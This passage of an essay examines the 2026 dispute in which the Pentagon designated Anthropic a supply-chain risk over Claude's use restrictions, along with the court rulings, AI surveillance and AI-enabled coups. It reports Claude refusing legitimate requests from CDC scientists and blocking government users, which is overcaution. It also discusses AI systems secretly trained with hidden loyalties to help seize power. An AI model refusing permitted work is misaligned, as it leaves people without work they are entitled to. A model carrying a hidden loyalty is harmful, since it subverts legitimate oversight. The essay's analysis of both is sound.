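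In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 then extended the demand to every AI supplier. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, continued to exchange draft terms by email.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and argued that where it is legal, the law has failed to keep up with AI. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to control them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving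 the models, and wrote that it had not accepted.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until five in the afternoon on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms connected to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They are easier to reconcile if Hegseth's concern was the company's control over a valuable product, since he could remove that control by compelling the company to supply it or by doing without it. Fear of sabotage would explain the two threats much less well, because it would be foolish to force a suspected saboteur to supply your software.

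Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March he formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on the latest draft contract.

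The Pentagon's case relied partly on an incident during a military operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier questions about the use of Claude in the operation. Lin found no evidence that the company tried to stop that use, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The appeal judges still thought the incident gave officials reason to wonder whether Claude would work when they needed it.

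### Two laws and two rulings

The designations relied on different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court judged the financial harm to one company less serious than the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

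| | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
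| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |

Lin held that the 2010 law was about hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government first argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later dropped that claim, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and each replacement must pass the Pentagon's tests. The government also accepted that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to understand. That left the government with only its distrust of the company, and Lin did not think that stubborn bargaining or public criticism could make a supplier an adversary.

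Lin also found that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in the posts announcing the measures, and Michael's memorandum listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. Hegseth had skipped required steps, including explaining to Congress why milder measures would not be enough. The government conceded that he had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, about the limits of the president's constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

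The appeal judges considered a broader law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these refusals had stopped government users more than once. On his reading, deliberately training a model to refuse manipulates how it works, even if the motive is good. Because Anthropic was able and willing to build its contract terms into a model, he thought officials could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

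Katsas found no free-speech violation because he concluded that Hegseth had acted over the contract, not the company's opinions. Hegseth had also given Anthropic prompt notice and a chance to reply, although the reply came after the exclusion began. The 2018 law allows such a delay when there is an urgent national security need, and the war on Iran had started three days before the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

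Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to apply to an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the wording differs, but not about why Hegseth acted. Lin's account fits the posts and the memorandum better, but Katsas reasonably pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the trouble began when it refused the contract term. Officials may have wanted another supplier because of the refusal, and wanted to punish Anthropic because of the publicity. In that case, the refusal would explain why the Pentagon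 stopped buying Claude, but not why it tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

The courts also disagreed about how dangerous the refusals were. In one example, Claude refused requests from scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is poor evidence about the military version, though it shows that training can block legitimate work by accident. The Pentagon's tests might also miss rare refusals, but they might miss them in models from companies that accept all lawful uses too, because a contract term does not guarantee how a model will behave.

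Katsas's definition of manipulation could apply far beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether supply-chain risks would include a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud company that threatened to cut off a non-paying customer. The majority could answer that the law also requires a real threat to national security and a finding that milder measures won't work. But those requirements would offer little protection if judges nearly always accepted the government's word on both.

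### Where the dispute stood in November

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public by the end of November.

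The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon has not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, and that some of its instructions to contractors may go further than the law allows.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities. His description of the terms is hard to reconcile with the court record. RedState's account of the appeal ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted, and Amodei's statement names only the two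 exceptions. Parts of the government still wanted the company's products. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in April, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

### Turning the tool on citizens

The exception for domestic surveillance reflects a wider objection to the best-tools argument, which is that the state may acquire a new power at home without deciding to. A general-purpose model bought to analyse foreign intelligence can analyse citizens' records just as well, whereas a missile battery bought to defend a city is of little use for monitoring its residents.

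In the United States, a gap in the law makes government surveillance easier. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But government agencies can buy similar records from data brokers, who collect them from sources such as phone apps. According to Amodei's statement, the government can also buy records of Americans' web browsing and associations this way. AI could combine these scattered details into a picture of each person's life.

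Removing names from such records gives little protection. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Someone who knows where you live and work, and two other places you have been, can probably find the rest of your movements.

Until recently, the cost of labour limited what a government could do with this information. If an analyst needs two hours to compile a file on one person, files on a million people would take 1,000 analysts about a year. If an AI model could compile each file for ten cents, the whole set would cost $100,000. This would require no change in the law. The files would also contain mistakes, and as with the classifier looking for combatants in a city, even a small error rate would put many innocent people on a list of suspects.

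The need for many willing people has also protected countries against coups. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse.

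Suppose a president needs 100 commanders to obey an illegal order, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 per cent. If machines that always obey replace all but ten of the commanders, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. These figures exaggerate how safe it was to rely on 100 commanders, because real officers watch what their colleagues do and a coup can survive a few refusals. But they show why reducing the number of people involved matters, even if each remaining officer is as likely to refuse as before.

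Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could openly make military AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a system to serve him, and later models might inherit that loyalty. Or a few people could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. They recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and giving more than one institution access to powerful systems.

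These recommendations conflict with treating every refusal as a defect. Soldiers in most democracies have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders. An AI system that carried out every order would lack that restraint, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would not stop it from obeying an illegal one. A military system may therefore need to refuse some orders, although a mistaken refusal during an attack could lead to deaths.

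It would be unwise to let suppliers write these refusals alone, because the head of an AI company might also want power. A company that trains a military model could give it a hidden loyalty, so Michael's worry about hidden biases was reasonable in general, even though the government had no evidence that Anthropic had built any into Claude. A contract that permits all lawful uses does not reduce this danger, because a dishonest supplier would sign it too.

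### Who should set the limits

The usual reply is that legislatures and courts should protect citizens from their own government. Legislators answer to voters, and a law applies to every supplier, whereas Anthropic's refusal restricts only Anthropic and the Pentagon can turn to others. A law is also harder to abandon than Google's promise was. Companies may also draw their limits badly, and a supplier that alone decides which searches are allowed takes over part of a court's job. "Mass domestic surveillance", for example, has no exact meaning, so it is unclear whether the term covers a search of purchased records for foreign spies near a naval base, which would include many innocent Americans.

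This reply is convincing about who should make the final decision, but less so about what should happen before a legislature acts. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. A company that refuses to analyse such data does not overrule Congress, because Congress has not required anyone to analyse it.

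Courts have difficulty supervising secret programmes. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an American surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Citizens may have the same problem with AI surveillance, since an agency will seldom tell them that it has compiled a file on them. Engineers who work on a system may know more about its capabilities than any judge, but they may not know how the agency uses it. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude.

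A legislature could reduce the conflict by deciding which conditions a supplier may impose. It could let companies exclude uses in advance, but forbid them to demand a phone call during an operation or to switch off a system that troops were relying on. Companies would have to disclose any refusals they had deliberately trained into their models, and the armed forces would test for others. A supplier that wanted to leave would have to give its customer enough notice to replace the tool. Anthropic had already offered much of this, including help with moving to another supplier. The Pentagon could still choose a company with fewer conditions, but it would have no reason to treat an openly stated limit as sabotage.
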